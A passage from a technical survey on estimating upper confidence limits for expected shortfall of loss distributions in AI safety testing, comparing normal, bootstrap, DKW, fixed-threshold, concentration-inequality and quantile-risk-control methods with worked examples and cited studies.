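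The expected tail count $n\beta$ replaces $n$ because runs outside the tail only help locate the threshold. If losses are as spread out in the worst 1% as in the worst 5%, measuring the worst 1% equally precisely takes five times as many runs. To get a one-sided 95% upper limit, the tester fills in the formula with sample values and adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the estimate.

*Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view* (Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues, 2008) proves that this type of interval is asymptotically valid if the loss has a finite variance and its distribution has no jump at the threshold. Zwingmann and Holzmann show that the normal approximation for expected shortfall holds even when losses near the threshold are so sparse that the threshold is hard to estimate. The bracketed expression in the minimisation formula is flat around its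 minimum, so a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result.

Their theorem also assumes that the loss distribution has no jump at the threshold, but severity scales with only a few levels produce jumps. The approximation still works in large samples when the threshold lies well inside a group of equal losses, because the sample threshold then almost always equals the true one. It fails when the worst fraction $\beta$ ends exactly at the boundary between two severity levels. In a pass-or-fail test with $p=\beta$, for example, the true expected shortfall is 1. The estimate can fall below 1 but never above it, so it can't follow a bell curve centred on 1.

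The plug-in estimate also tends to be too low. For any fixed $t$, the sample version of the bracket is correct on average, but the estimate uses whichever $t$ makes the bracket smallest in that sample. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* reports that this bias can be significant in small samples and proves that no unbiased estimator exists unless the analyst assumes a particular shape for the distribution. The variance formula does not account for the bias, so an upper limit built from it adds a margin to an estimate that is too low on average.

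### A test with no severe failure

In 1,000 runs of the agent from the running example, there are almost always more than 50 harmful ones, so the worst 50 consist of the $k$ severe failures (loss 1) and $50-k$ minor harms (loss 0.2). The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}=\frac{k\times 1+(50-k)\times 0.2}{50}=0.2+0.016\,k.$$

Its estimated standard error is 16 times the standard error of the observed failure rate $k/n$. The most likely results are as follows.

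| Severe failures | Chance | Estimate | Estimated standard error | "95%" upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.216 | 0.016 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.232 | 0.023 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.248 | 0.028 | 0.294 |

The true expected shortfall is 0.232. When a test finds no severe failures, the interval shrinks to a single point below this value. Every other result gives an upper limit above it, so the nominal 95% limit covers the true value in about 86.5% of tests. The Wald limit covers the failure rate exactly as often, because expected shortfall for this agent is $0.2+16p$ and the ES limit is the Wald limit rescaled in the same way.

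The variance formula is accurate when the true values are filled in. The true variance within the tail is 0.0246, and the threshold adds 0.0010. Dividing their sum by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0226, which matches the actual spread of the estimate over repeated tests. But the tester has only sample values to fill in, which causes the same problem as with the Wald limit.

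Nearly all of the 50 losses expected in the tail are minor harms, which provide no information about how often severe ones occur. Ten times as many runs would raise the expected count to 500, but if severe failures were also ten times rarer, the chance of seeing none would still be 13.5%. The test therefore needs both a large $n\beta$ and enough observations of the losses that account for most of the variance.

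A limit 0.032 below the true value of 0.232 may not matter much, but the error would be far larger if a severe harm scored 100 instead of 1. The true expected shortfall would then be 4.19, and 13.5% of tests would still give an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of zero. Coverage would again be 86.5%, but in the tests that missed, the true value would be about 21 times the upper limit.

### Why the bootstrap has the same problem

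The bootstrap avoids the variance formula by recomputing expected shortfall on many resamples of the observed losses. In the version that Brazauskas and colleagues describe, the tester finds how far from the original estimate the interval must reach to include 95% of the recomputed values, and extends it that far on each side. The more common *percentile bootstrap* uses quantiles of the recomputed values as the interval's endpoints.

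Every resample consists of observed losses, so it can't contain a severity that the test never produced. If none of the agent's 1,000 runs is severe, the bootstrap interval also shrinks to 0.2. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because resampling adds no new runs.

For the percentile bootstrap, this sets a strict limit on coverage. An average of observed losses can't exceed the largest observed loss, so neither can the interval's upper end. The interval must miss whenever all the losses in the test lie below the true expected shortfall. Its coverage is therefore at most

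$$1-\big(1-P(L>\mathrm{ES})\big)^n.$$

This ceiling is easy to calculate for standard distributions. The table uses exponential losses and *Pareto* losses. A Pareto loss exceeds $x$ with probability proportional to $x^{-a}$, so a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail.

| Highest possible coverage, worst 5% | 20 runs ($n\beta=1$) | 100 runs ($n\beta=5$) | 250 runs ($n\beta=12.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 31% | 84% | 99% |
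| Pareto, $a=3$ | 26% | 78% | 98% |
| Pareto, $a=2$ | 22% | 72% | 96% |
| Pareto, $a=1.5$ | 18% | 62% | 91% |

Actual coverage cannot exceed the ceiling. With an expected tail count of 5, no percentile interval for these losses can reach 95% coverage, whatever confidence level the tester chooses. At 250 runs, the ceiling is below 95% only for the heaviest tail, but the interval may still fall short for the others.

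### What simulations have found

Bootstrap intervals for dependent data have also covered the true value too rarely in simulations. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) studies the expected shortfall of the next value in a time series, given its past. For the worst 5% of outcomes, it simulated 2,000 series at each sample size and built a 95% interval for each series from 2,000 bootstrap replications. Coverage was below 95% across sample sizes, which the paper attributes to an effective sample size of only $n\beta$. The paper still describes the method's average coverage as good, but finds that expected shortfall needs larger samples than the tail threshold does.

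Manistre and Hancock are more optimistic. In *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), they describe a check on an actuarial model with 5,000 simulated scenarios. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 scenarios and computed an interval from each sample. The spread of the estimates, corrected for the overlap between samples, implied a standard error of 354, close to the formula's average of 346, and 94 of the 100 nominal 95% intervals covered their target. They report that they had yet to see the theory fail materially in practice, but warn that no formula is guaranteed to work in all circumstances.

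This is good evidence that the standard error was right for that model, but weaker evidence about coverage. Even if the 100 samples had been independent, 94 successes would be compatible with a true coverage of about 87% to 98%. Manistre and Hancock recommend that practitioners repeat the check on their own models, but the check can't reveal a severity that is missing from the large sample. If an agent fails severely once in 5,000 runs on average, a large sample of 5,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no severe failures, in which case the smaller samples drawn from it won't contain any either.

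### Heavy tails and the variance formula

Losses such as money lost or records exposed have no natural maximum, and a few extreme cases can dominate their average. For Pareto losses, the standard error as a share of the true expected shortfall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\beta}\left(\frac{1}{a(a-2)}+\frac{1-\beta}{a^2}\right)}.$$

With 50 expected tail observations from a Pareto tail with index $a$, the relative standard error of estimated expected shortfall is about 5% when $a=5$, 9% when $a=3$ and 32% when $a=2.1$. At $a=2$ the variance becomes infinite and the formula no longer applies. Expected shortfall remains finite until $a$ falls to 1, so when $a$ is between 1 and 2 the tester is estimating a well-defined quantity with an interval that has no theoretical basis. Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010) point out that the established normal approximation does not cover this case.

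The tester can't see the problem in the software's output, because any finite set of losses has a finite sample variance. The reported standard error looks normal until a much larger loss arrives, and then both the estimate and its standard error jump.

One response is to assume a shape for the extreme tail and fit it to the largest losses. Laidi, Rassoul and Ould Rouis (2020), in *Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation in the case of heavy-tailed losses*, do this for losses with a finite mean but infinite variance. They correct a bias in the estimated extreme quantiles, prove that the resulting estimator is asymptotically normal, and use simulations to compare its error with an older estimator's. This restores a normal approximation, but the guarantee is still asymptotic and now also depends on the assumed tail shape.

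A fitted tail can also imply that expected shortfall is infinite. This happened with one dataset in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022), which fits the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses beyond a high threshold. In the paper's examples with 50 observations, expected shortfall needs a larger bias correction than the tail threshold does.

More data don't always improve an interval's coverage if the fitted tail shape is wrong. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested 95% bootstrap intervals for the probability of a rare event driven by heavy-tailed inputs. Samples of 10,000 to 1,000,000 observations were too small for the standard bootstrap to work well. When the paper fitted a generalised Pareto tail to each resample instead, coverage in some settings fell as the sample grew, even to zero. This probably happened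 because the extra data narrowed the interval around a biased estimate. The experiments didn't test intervals for expected shortfall, but any ES estimate from a fitted tail relies on the same extrapolation.

Many safety scores have a fixed maximum, so their variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies. As the running example shows, this does little to ensure that the interval is accurate at a given sample size.

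### Comparing models with few tail observations

Analysts also use expected shortfall to rank models, which requires estimates precise enough to tell the models apart. *Finite-Sample Precision Limits for Expected Shortfall Forecast Comparisons* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how often financial forecasts are that precise. It uses 250 trading days and the worst 2.5% of outcomes, as in international bank rules, so the expected number of tail observations is only 6.25.

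The preprint defines a *precision floor*, the standard deviation of the tail losses divided by $\sqrt{n\beta}$. It compares four forecasting methods on 24 assets, for a total of 144 pairwise comparisons, by the average correction that each method's ES forecasts need. A comparison is fragile if the two methods' corrections differ by less than their combined floors. In the main analysis, 29 comparisons (20.1%) were fragile. Estimating the noise by resampling blocks of days raised the share to 22.9%, and other choices gave between 16% and 29%.

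The required precision can be unattainable in practice. For a standard heavy-tailed distribution and the worst 0.5% of outcomes, the preprint reports that a 10% tolerance would require about 44,700 trading days. In its simulations, with 50,000 samples per setting, the standard-error formula was accurate to roughly 10–15% for independent data, even with 6.25 expected tail observations.

That result concerns the size of the standard error, not the coverage of an interval, and the preprint states that its floor is neither a confidence interval nor a test. In the running example, the formula gives exactly the right standard error, but the upper limit covers the true value only 86.5% of the time. An analyst must also estimate the tail's standard deviation from the same few losses. In the preprint's simulations, 5% of the estimated floors were less than a quarter of the average floor, and 5% were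 more than 2.3 times the average.

The floor also omits the variance from estimating the threshold. With exponential losses, this omission makes the floor about 29% smaller than the full standard error. On the other hand, the screen treats the errors of two forecasts as independent, although both forecasts come from the same market data. This probably makes the screen flag too many pairs. The figure of about one in five is best read as a sign that small tail samples often can't support a ranking.

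### Expected shortfall in a safety benchmark

In the SHARP benchmark, Abhishek and colleagues apply these methods to AI safety, with an expected tail count of about 45. They resampled the 901 prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model, and took 95% percentile intervals. Expected shortfall ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 1.31 to 2.00) to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B (interval 6.89 to 10.17).

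Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult prompt tends to affect several models at once. Abhishek and colleagues also computed intervals for the difference between each pair of models, and 44 of the 55 excluded zero. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly, which is reasonable with so few tail observations.

The intervals are less suited to an absolute claim about one model. SHARP puts its harm scores on a logarithmic scale and uses a small constant to keep the logarithm finite. With that constant, the highest possible score on one type of harm becomes a loss of about 13.8. One more prompt with such a score would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's expected shortfall by roughly 0.3, about the distance from its estimate to the upper end of its interval. The bootstrap can include such a prompt only if one is already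 in the data.

Abhishek and colleagues also collected only one answer to each prompt. They note that their intervals therefore account for the choice of prompts, but not for variation among a model's possible answers to the same prompt or for changes in the kinds of prompts users send.

SHARP proposes selecting models by comparing their expected shortfall with a tolerance. If the comparison uses the estimate alone, a tolerance of 4 would admit Qwen3-235B, whose estimate is 3.90 but whose interval extends to 4.67. Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, simulated what happens when a decision-maker treats an estimated risk as the true one. In each of 1,000 runs, they estimated tail thresholds from 200 days of simulated returns. Losses exceeded the estimated 5% threshold 5.32% of the time with one method, and the estimated 1% threshold 1.53% of the time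 with another.

They propose replacing the estimate with an upper confidence limit, but they assume that a valid one-sided limit is already available. When the precision of an estimate is unknown, they recommend doubling the estimate. In the running example, a test with no severe failure would then give a limit of 0.4, which is above the true value of 0.232. If a severe harm scored 100, the limit would still be 0.4, less than a tenth of the true value of 4.19.

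## Finite-sample upper limits for expected shortfall

When a test contains no severe failure, the observed losses don't show how bad one would be. A valid upper limit has to allow for losses the test never produced, so the tester needs outside information about how large a loss can get.

### Why unlimited losses rule out a limit

Suppose a tester has a formula that turns $n$ losses into an upper limit $U$, and claims at least 95% coverage for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Any agent can be altered so that each run has a tiny probability $\eta$ of causing a huge loss $M$ and otherwise goes as before. There is a probability of $(1-\eta)^n$ that the altered agent causes no huge loss in $n$ runs, in which case its test looks the same as a test of the original agent. But its expected shortfall is at least $\eta M/\beta$, because the huge losses fall in the worst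 fraction $\beta$ of outcomes.

If the claim is true, $U$ is at least $\eta M/\beta$ in at least 95% of the altered agent's tests. The same must hold for the original agent, except in the small share of tests, at most $1-(1-\eta)^n$, in which the two agents' results could differ. That share does not depend on $M$, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large, so $U$ must be infinite in nearly 95% of the original agent's tests. Letting $\eta$ shrink to zero raises this to at least 95%.

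With 1,000 runs and $\eta$ equal to one in a million, the two agents' tests differ with probability at most one in 1,000. A loss of one million with probability $\eta$ adds about 20 to the expected shortfall for the worst 5%, and a loss of one billion adds about 20,000.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that the mean has the same problem. Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, because the altered agent's variance is also finite, but a known upper bound on the variance would. The problem affects only upper limits. A tester who knows that losses cannot be negative can still put a lower limit on expected shortfall, and so can show that a system is dangerous even when they can't show that it is safe.

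### What a capped severity scale assumes

The usual solution is to assume a maximum loss, which testers can rescale to 1. Sometimes the system enforces this maximum. For example, an agent that pays from an account with a hard limit of $10,000 can't spend more than that.

More often, the maximum comes from the grading scale. If the worst grade is 1, an agent that wipes one company's backups scores the same as one that wipes a thousand companies' backups. An upper limit on expected shortfall then limits the average score in the tail, and it supports a claim about harm only to the extent that the top grade covers everything that could happen.

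The cap can also depend on a technical choice, such as the small constant that sets SHARP's highest loss at about 13.8. A constant a thousand times smaller would raise the cap by 6.9, and any valid upper limit would have to allow for losses up to the new cap. For losses between 0 and 1, however, a tester can guarantee coverage at every sample size without knowing anything else about the distribution.

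### A limit from a band around the distribution

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a run's loss is at most $x$, and let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ test runs with a loss of at most $x$. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality* limits how far the second can lie above the first. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (for $\delta$ up to 0.5),

$$F(x)\ \ge\ F_n(x)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x\text{ at once},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

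This inequality gives an upper limit on expected shortfall. The tester computes $\varepsilon$, then replaces the lowest fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observed losses with 1. This produces the worst distribution that the band allows, and its expected shortfall is the upper limit. Whenever the band holds, the true distribution has no more weight on high losses than this one, so the true expected shortfall can't exceed the limit.

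Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, published this limit as a weighted sum of the gaps between consecutive sorted losses. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, showed that for $\varepsilon<\beta$ it is the same as

$$U=\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\times 1+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_{\beta-\varepsilon},$$

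where the last term is the average of the worst share $\beta-\varepsilon$ of the observed losses. The limit therefore assigns the maximum loss to part of the tail and uses the data for the rest.

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0387. If the running example produces no severe failure, the altered distribution has 3.87% of its weight at a loss of 1, and minor harms fill the other 1.13% of the tail. The limit is

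$$\frac{0.0387\times 1+0.0113\times 0.2}{0.05}\approx 0.82,$$

compared with a true value of 0.232. It is valid but says little, since a loss between 0 and 1 can't have an expected shortfall above 1 anyway.

When $\varepsilon$ reaches $\beta$, the altered tail consists entirely of maximum losses and the limit equals 1 whatever the test found. To get an informative limit, the tester needs

$$n>\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\beta^2},$$

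which is 600 runs for the worst 5% and 14,979 for the worst 1%. Useful limits require far more. Even if every observed loss is zero, the limit for the worst 5% falls to 0.1 only after about 59,900 runs.

The band is so loose in the tail because it has the same width everywhere. The share of runs below a given loss varies most from test to test near the middle of the distribution, and much less in the tail. A severe failure here has probability 0.002, so its observed share in 1,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.0014, but the band allows for an error 27 times that size.

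### The fewest runs any valid limit needs

A better method can reduce this requirement, but only so far. Consider a pass-or-fail system that fails in exactly a fraction $\beta$ of runs. Its expected shortfall is 1, and it passes every run of a test with probability $(1-\beta)^n$. If that probability exceeds $\delta$, a limit below 1 after an all-zero test would be too low too often. Every valid method must therefore report 1 after such a test unless

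$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\beta)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this means at least 59 runs for the worst 5% and 299 for the worst 1%. The same numbers of runs without a failure would show a failure rate below 5% or 1%, respectively. They match because the limit must also cover pass-or-fail systems.

The same argument gives a lower bound on the limit for larger tests. A pass-or-fail system with failure rate $p$ below $\beta$ has expected shortfall $p/\beta$, and it produces an all-zero test with probability above $\delta$ as long as $p$ is below $1-\delta^{1/n}$. After an all-zero test, a valid limit therefore can't be lower than $(1-\delta^{1/n})/\beta$, or about $3/(n\beta)$ at 95% confidence. The expected tail count $n\beta$ must exceed roughly 3 for any distribution-free limit to be informative, and it must reach about 30 for the limit to fall to 0.1. For the worst 5%, a tail count of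 30 requires 600 runs, and the band only starts to be informative at that same number.

### A threshold fixed in advance

A simple method reaches this floor. The minimisation formula for expected shortfall holds as an upper bound at every $t$, so the tester can choose a $t$ before the test and needs to limit only the average excess over it. If losses can't exceed 1, no excess is larger than $1-t$, and only runs with a loss above $t$ have any excess at all. Hence

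$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta\ \le\ t+\frac{(1-t)\,P(L>t)}{\beta}\ \le\ t+\frac{(1-t)\,p_U}{\beta},$$

where $p_U$ is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit on $P(L>t)$. The first inequality is always true, and the second holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every sample size. A result above 1 means that the limit is uninformative. With $t=0$ and an all-zero test, the formula gives exactly the floor.

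In the running example, a tester who knows the severity scale would choose $t=0.2$, the score of a minor harm. After 1,000 runs with no severe failure, $p_U$ is 0.00299 and the limit is

$$0.2+\frac{0.8\times 0.00299}{0.05}\approx 0.248.$$

This table shows the 95% upper limits from the three methods for tests with at most two severe failures. The true value is 0.232.

| Severe failures in 1,000 runs | Large-sample normal limit | Fixed threshold, $t=0.2$ | DKW band |
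|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.276 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.851 |

The fixed-threshold limit is above the true value for this agent whatever the test result, whereas the normal limit is above it in 86.5% of tests. The guarantee raises the limit by about 0.03 when the test contains one or two severe failures. If a severe harm scored 100 and the tester knew that this was the maximum, the same calculation would give a limit of 6.17 after a test without severe failures, about one and a half times the true value of 4.19. The normal limit would still be 0.2.

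No valid method can always report an upper limit below 0.248 after a test without a severe failure. If minor harms are as common as in the running example, an agent with a severe-failure rate just below 0.00299 has an expected shortfall just below 0.248, and it completes 1,000 runs without a severe failure slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that always reported less than 0.248 after such a test would therefore understate the expected shortfall of some agent of this kind too often to be valid.

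The limit depends heavily on $t$. With $t=0$, every minor harm would count as a maximum loss and the limit would be 1. With $t=0.5$, the limit would be 0.53, because the formula never gives a value below $t$. A tester who is unsure which threshold to use can fix ten candidates in advance, compute a limit for each at 99.5% confidence and report the lowest. The ten error probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the reported limit is still valid at 95% confidence. A candidate threshold of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.285 after a test with no severe failure. Reporting the lowest of many limits computed at 95% confidence each would not carry the same guarantee.

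The formula also treats every loss above $t$ as the worst possible loss. Suppose a test produces two failures that score 0.4 instead of 1. The fixed-threshold limit is still 0.301, although the plug-in estimate is only 0.208. A second threshold at 0.4 helps, because a loss between 0.2 and 0.4 exceeds the first threshold by at most 0.2. With an exact limit $p_{0.2}$ on the probability of exceeding 0.2 and another, $p_{0.4}$, on the probability of exceeding 0.4, both at 97.5% confidence, the tester gets

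$$0.2+\frac{0.2\,p_{0.2}+0.6\,p_{0.4}}{0.05}\approx 0.273.$$

If the scale has only a few severity grades, a tester can give each grade its own threshold in this way. If scores vary continuously, two or three thresholds leave wide gaps between them, so methods that use all the sorted losses become more attractive.

### Concentration inequalities

Another family of limits adds a margin to the plug-in estimate. A *concentration inequality* gives the largest probability with which an estimate can miss its target by a stated amount. D. B. Brown, who is not the Brown of the binomial paper, proved the first ones for expected shortfall in 2007. For losses between 0 and 1, his result implies the upper limit

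$$U=\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}+\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{n\beta}}.$$

The margin of Brown's limit depends on the expected tail count $n\beta$, as the large-sample standard error does, whereas the band's margin is proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt n)$. Brown's limit therefore improves relative to the band as the tail fraction $\beta$ shrinks. With 10,000 runs and a tail fraction of 1%, Brown's margin is 0.45, while the band is uninformative.

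For the running example, the margin is 0.64, so a test without severe failures gives a limit of 0.84, slightly worse than the band's 0.82. The theorem requires a continuous loss distribution, which scores on a coarse severity scale do not have. A tester can easily fix this by adding a negligible amount of random noise to each score and applying the theorem to the noisy scores.

Thomas and Learned-Miller dropped the continuity assumption, and their upper limit requires a maximum loss but no minimum. They report that it can be looser than Brown's but was significantly tighter in most of their experiments. The comparison above explains both findings, since the band uses the actual losses in the tail, but a small $\beta$ loosens its limit more than it loosens Brown's. In a presentation of the work, they list as a drawback that their inequalities have the same asymptotic rates as Brown's.

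Brown's inequality for estimates that are too high had a worse dependence on $\beta$ than the one for estimates that are too low. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020), Wang and Gao corrected this in 2010, but their technique requires the loss to have both a minimum and a maximum. The correction helps show that a system's risk is above some value, but it does not lower Brown's upper limit, which already had the better dependence.

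Mhammedi and colleagues wanted a margin that shrinks when the observed risk is small. The margin in Brown's formula is the same for a system with no observed harm as for one that fails constantly, although the former's results vary much less. The main part of their margin is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}}{n\beta}},$$

and when the estimate is zero, only a term proportional to $1/(n\beta)$ remains, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. They proved the result for choosing among many learned models, but it also applies to a single fixed system, for which the penalty for choosing disappears.

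The improvement appears only in large tests. After 100,000 runs with no harm, their limit for the worst 5% is about 0.007. Brown's is 0.064, and the floor is 0.0006. After 1,000 such runs, their limit is 0.69, slightly worse than Brown's 0.64. In the running example with no severe failure, their limit exceeds 1.

The table gives the smallest test that can produce an informative 95% limit, assuming that every observed loss is zero.

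| Method | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for any valid method | 59 | 299 |
| Fixed threshold, $t=0$ | 59 | 299 |
| Brown (2007) | 410 | 2,048 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 684 | 3,582 |
| DKW band | 600 | 14,979 |

Most of the difference comes from constants that the proofs need. A theorem with the right dependence on $n$ and $\beta$ may still be a poor choice for a test of 1,000 runs, so testers should put their own values into each formula before choosing a theorem.

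### Quantile risk control

The band would give a tighter limit on expected shortfall if it were narrow in the tail and wide in the middle. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) builds such bands from the sorted losses $X_{(1)}\le\dots\le X_{(n)}$, called *order statistics*. The method uses the fact that, for every continuous loss distribution, the probability $F(X_{(i)})$ of a loss no larger than the $i$-th smallest observed loss follows a Beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n-i+1$. With ties, this probability can only be larger, so the resulting limits remain valid.

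For each sorted loss, the tester computes a number $b_i$ such that $F(X_{(i)})\ge b_i$ holds with high confidence. The tester then assumes the worst distribution consistent with all these bounds, which puts the leftover probability $1-b_n$ at the maximum possible loss. The expected shortfall of this distribution is the upper limit.

The simplest case uses a single sorted loss. For the largest of 1,000 losses, $b_n$ at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/1000}$, so the leftover probability is 0.00299. If the test contains no severe failure, the largest loss is 0.2 and the limit is 0.248. A threshold fixed at 0.2 gives the same limit, but the tester would have to choose it in advance. However, 86.5% of tests of this agent contain at least one severe failure, which makes the largest loss 1 and the limit uninformative.

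The sixth-largest loss is a safer threshold. If the test contains at most five severe failures, this loss equals 0.2 and the upper limit is 0.368, regardless of how many severe failures occurred. Because the threshold is set by its position in the sorted list, its value can vary from test to test, whereas with a fixed threshold the number of runs above it would vary.

Snell and colleagues use many positions at once instead of picking one. The statements for all positions must then hold together with probability 95%, so each one needs a higher confidence level. The *Berk–Jones* method gives every position the same individual confidence level. If that level is 99.5%, for example, the leftover probability above the largest of 1,000 losses is 0.0053, compared with 0.0387 for the DKW band. Snell and colleagues also propose a *truncated* version that ignores low losses, which don't affect expected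 shortfall, leaving more of the permitted error for the tail.

They tested these limits on an image-recognition task, using the validation data to choose the score above which a model reports an object. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times at 95% confidence. The average limits on expected shortfall and the average values on separate test data were as follows.

| Method | Upper limit | Value on test data |
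|---|---|---|
| Band of constant width (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The constant-width band has the same shape as the DKW band. Replacing it with the truncated Berk–Jones band cut the limit by more than half, but the limit was still twice the value on test data. Part of the remaining gap arises because the cut-off score is chosen from many candidates and the limit has to hold for all of them.

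A band also offers something that a fixed threshold does not. *Quantile-based risk measures* are weighted averages of the loss at different ranks,

$$R_\psi=\int_0^1\psi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $u$ of runs does not exceed, and the weights $\psi(u)$ are non-negative and integrate to 1. Expected shortfall gives weight $1/\beta$ to the worst fraction $\beta$ and none to the rest. Some authors call this family *distortion risk measures*. One band gives valid limits on all of them together, so an auditor can ask for the worst 5% after the developer has planned for the worst 10%. Truncation restricts this freedom to the part of the distribution that the tester chose to cover.

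This freedom makes the limits more conservative. Snell and colleagues found that their bands failed more often than the limits on particular risk measures, because a band can fail at a point that hardly affects expected shortfall while the limit on expected shortfall remains correct. A tester who needs only one number for one tail fraction therefore gets a more conservative limit in exchange for guarantees that won't be used.

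### Versions for language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the same bounds to choosing a prompt for a language model. Each candidate prompt produces its own distribution of losses on a validation set. The method computes an upper limit for each candidate so that all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. A developer can then pick the prompt with the lowest limit, or any prompt whose limit is below a tolerance, and the guarantee still holds for the chosen prompt.

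A simple way to achieve this, which Snell and colleagues use for their cut-off scores, is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. The penalty is modest because the limits depend on $\delta$ through a logarithm. With 20 prompts and 1,000 runs per prompt, if a candidate behaves like the running example and its test shows no severe failures, its fixed-threshold limit rises from 0.248 to 0.296. The smallest test that can give an informative limit for the worst 5% grows from 59 to 117 runs per prompt.

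Chen and colleagues proposed a tighter method for language models in 2025, but it relies on the large-sample normal approximation. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), Shi, Xi and colleagues compared this method with the older bounds on three tasks: finding polyps in medical images, labelling objects in photographs and recognising emotions in Reddit comments. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 200 observations to tune a model so that the average loss in the worst 20% of cases would stay below 0.4 with 90% confidence, then measured the risk on 500 other cases.

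The order-statistic and truncated Berk–Jones bounds kept the measured risk below 0.4 in essentially every trial, while the normal approximation did so in only about 84% of trials. The two bounds were so conservative that the risk averaged between about 0.03 and 0.08, and the models had to list roughly twice as many labels as with a less conservative method.

This result is weaker evidence against the normal approximation with 40 expected tail observations than it appears. Chen and colleagues' limit applies to the true risk, but Shi and colleagues compared it with the risk in a batch of 500 cases, which also varies by chance. Under a normal approximation, that extra variation alone would reduce coverage from 90% to about 86%, so only the remaining two percentage points suggest that the limit itself was too low.

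Shi and colleagues propose a method that bounds the expected shortfall of the batch itself. The 200 sorted calibration losses and the maximum possible loss divide the scale into 201 intervals. Before any data are seen, every way of distributing the 500 future losses over these intervals is equally likely. The method draws many such distributions at random, moves each future loss to the upper end of its interval and computes the expected shortfall for each draw. The limit is the value that 90% of the draws do not exceed. In the experiments, the method kept the measured risk below 0.4 in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials, with much smaller margins than the older bounds.

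The proof of the claimed finite-sample guarantee appears to have a gap for expected shortfall. The possible arrangements of future losses among the intervals between calibration losses are equally likely before the calibration losses are known, but not afterwards. If 200 calibration losses happen to be unusually low, more future losses than usual will fall in the highest interval. This doesn't affect the guarantee for the tail threshold, because the ranking of the arrangements from best to worst is always the same. For expected shortfall, the ranking depends on the calibration losses, but the proof treats it as fixed. The experimental results are encouraging, but until someone closes the gap, the method should be classed as a well-tested approximation rather than a guaranteed limit.

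Even with a complete proof, the guarantee would apply only to the next 500 cases, which suits a deployment of known size. It would not directly give an upper limit on the underlying expected shortfall of an agent that will run millions of times.

### What assumptions about the tail buy

If losses have no maximum, a tester can still get a finite limit by assuming that very large losses are rare enough. A loss with mean $\mu$ is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if

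$$E\,e^{\lambda L}\ \le\ e^{\lambda\mu+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every }\lambda,$$

which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $e^{\lambda L}$ over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes is at most $1/\beta$ times its overall average. Combining this with the definition and choosing the best positive $\lambda$ gives

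$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta\ \le\ \mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

A weaker assumption is that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, with no condition on the shape of the tail. The corresponding bound is

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta\ \le\ \mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

The following table shows how far above the mean expected shortfall can lie under each assumption.

| What the tester knows | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
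|---|---|---|
| Exact bell curve | $2.06\,\sigma$ | $2.67\,\sigma$ |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ | $2.45\,\sigma$ | $3.03\,\sigma$ |
| Standard deviation at most $\sigma$ | $4.36\,\sigma$ | $9.95\,\sigma$ |

The mean is also unknown, but with 1,000 runs a 95% upper limit on it adds only $0.08\,\sigma$ under the sub-Gaussian assumption and $0.14\,\sigma$ under the weaker one. These bounds are valid at every sample size if $\sigma$ is correct. Almost all of the limit is $\sigma$ times a constant, and the test runs are used only to estimate the mean.

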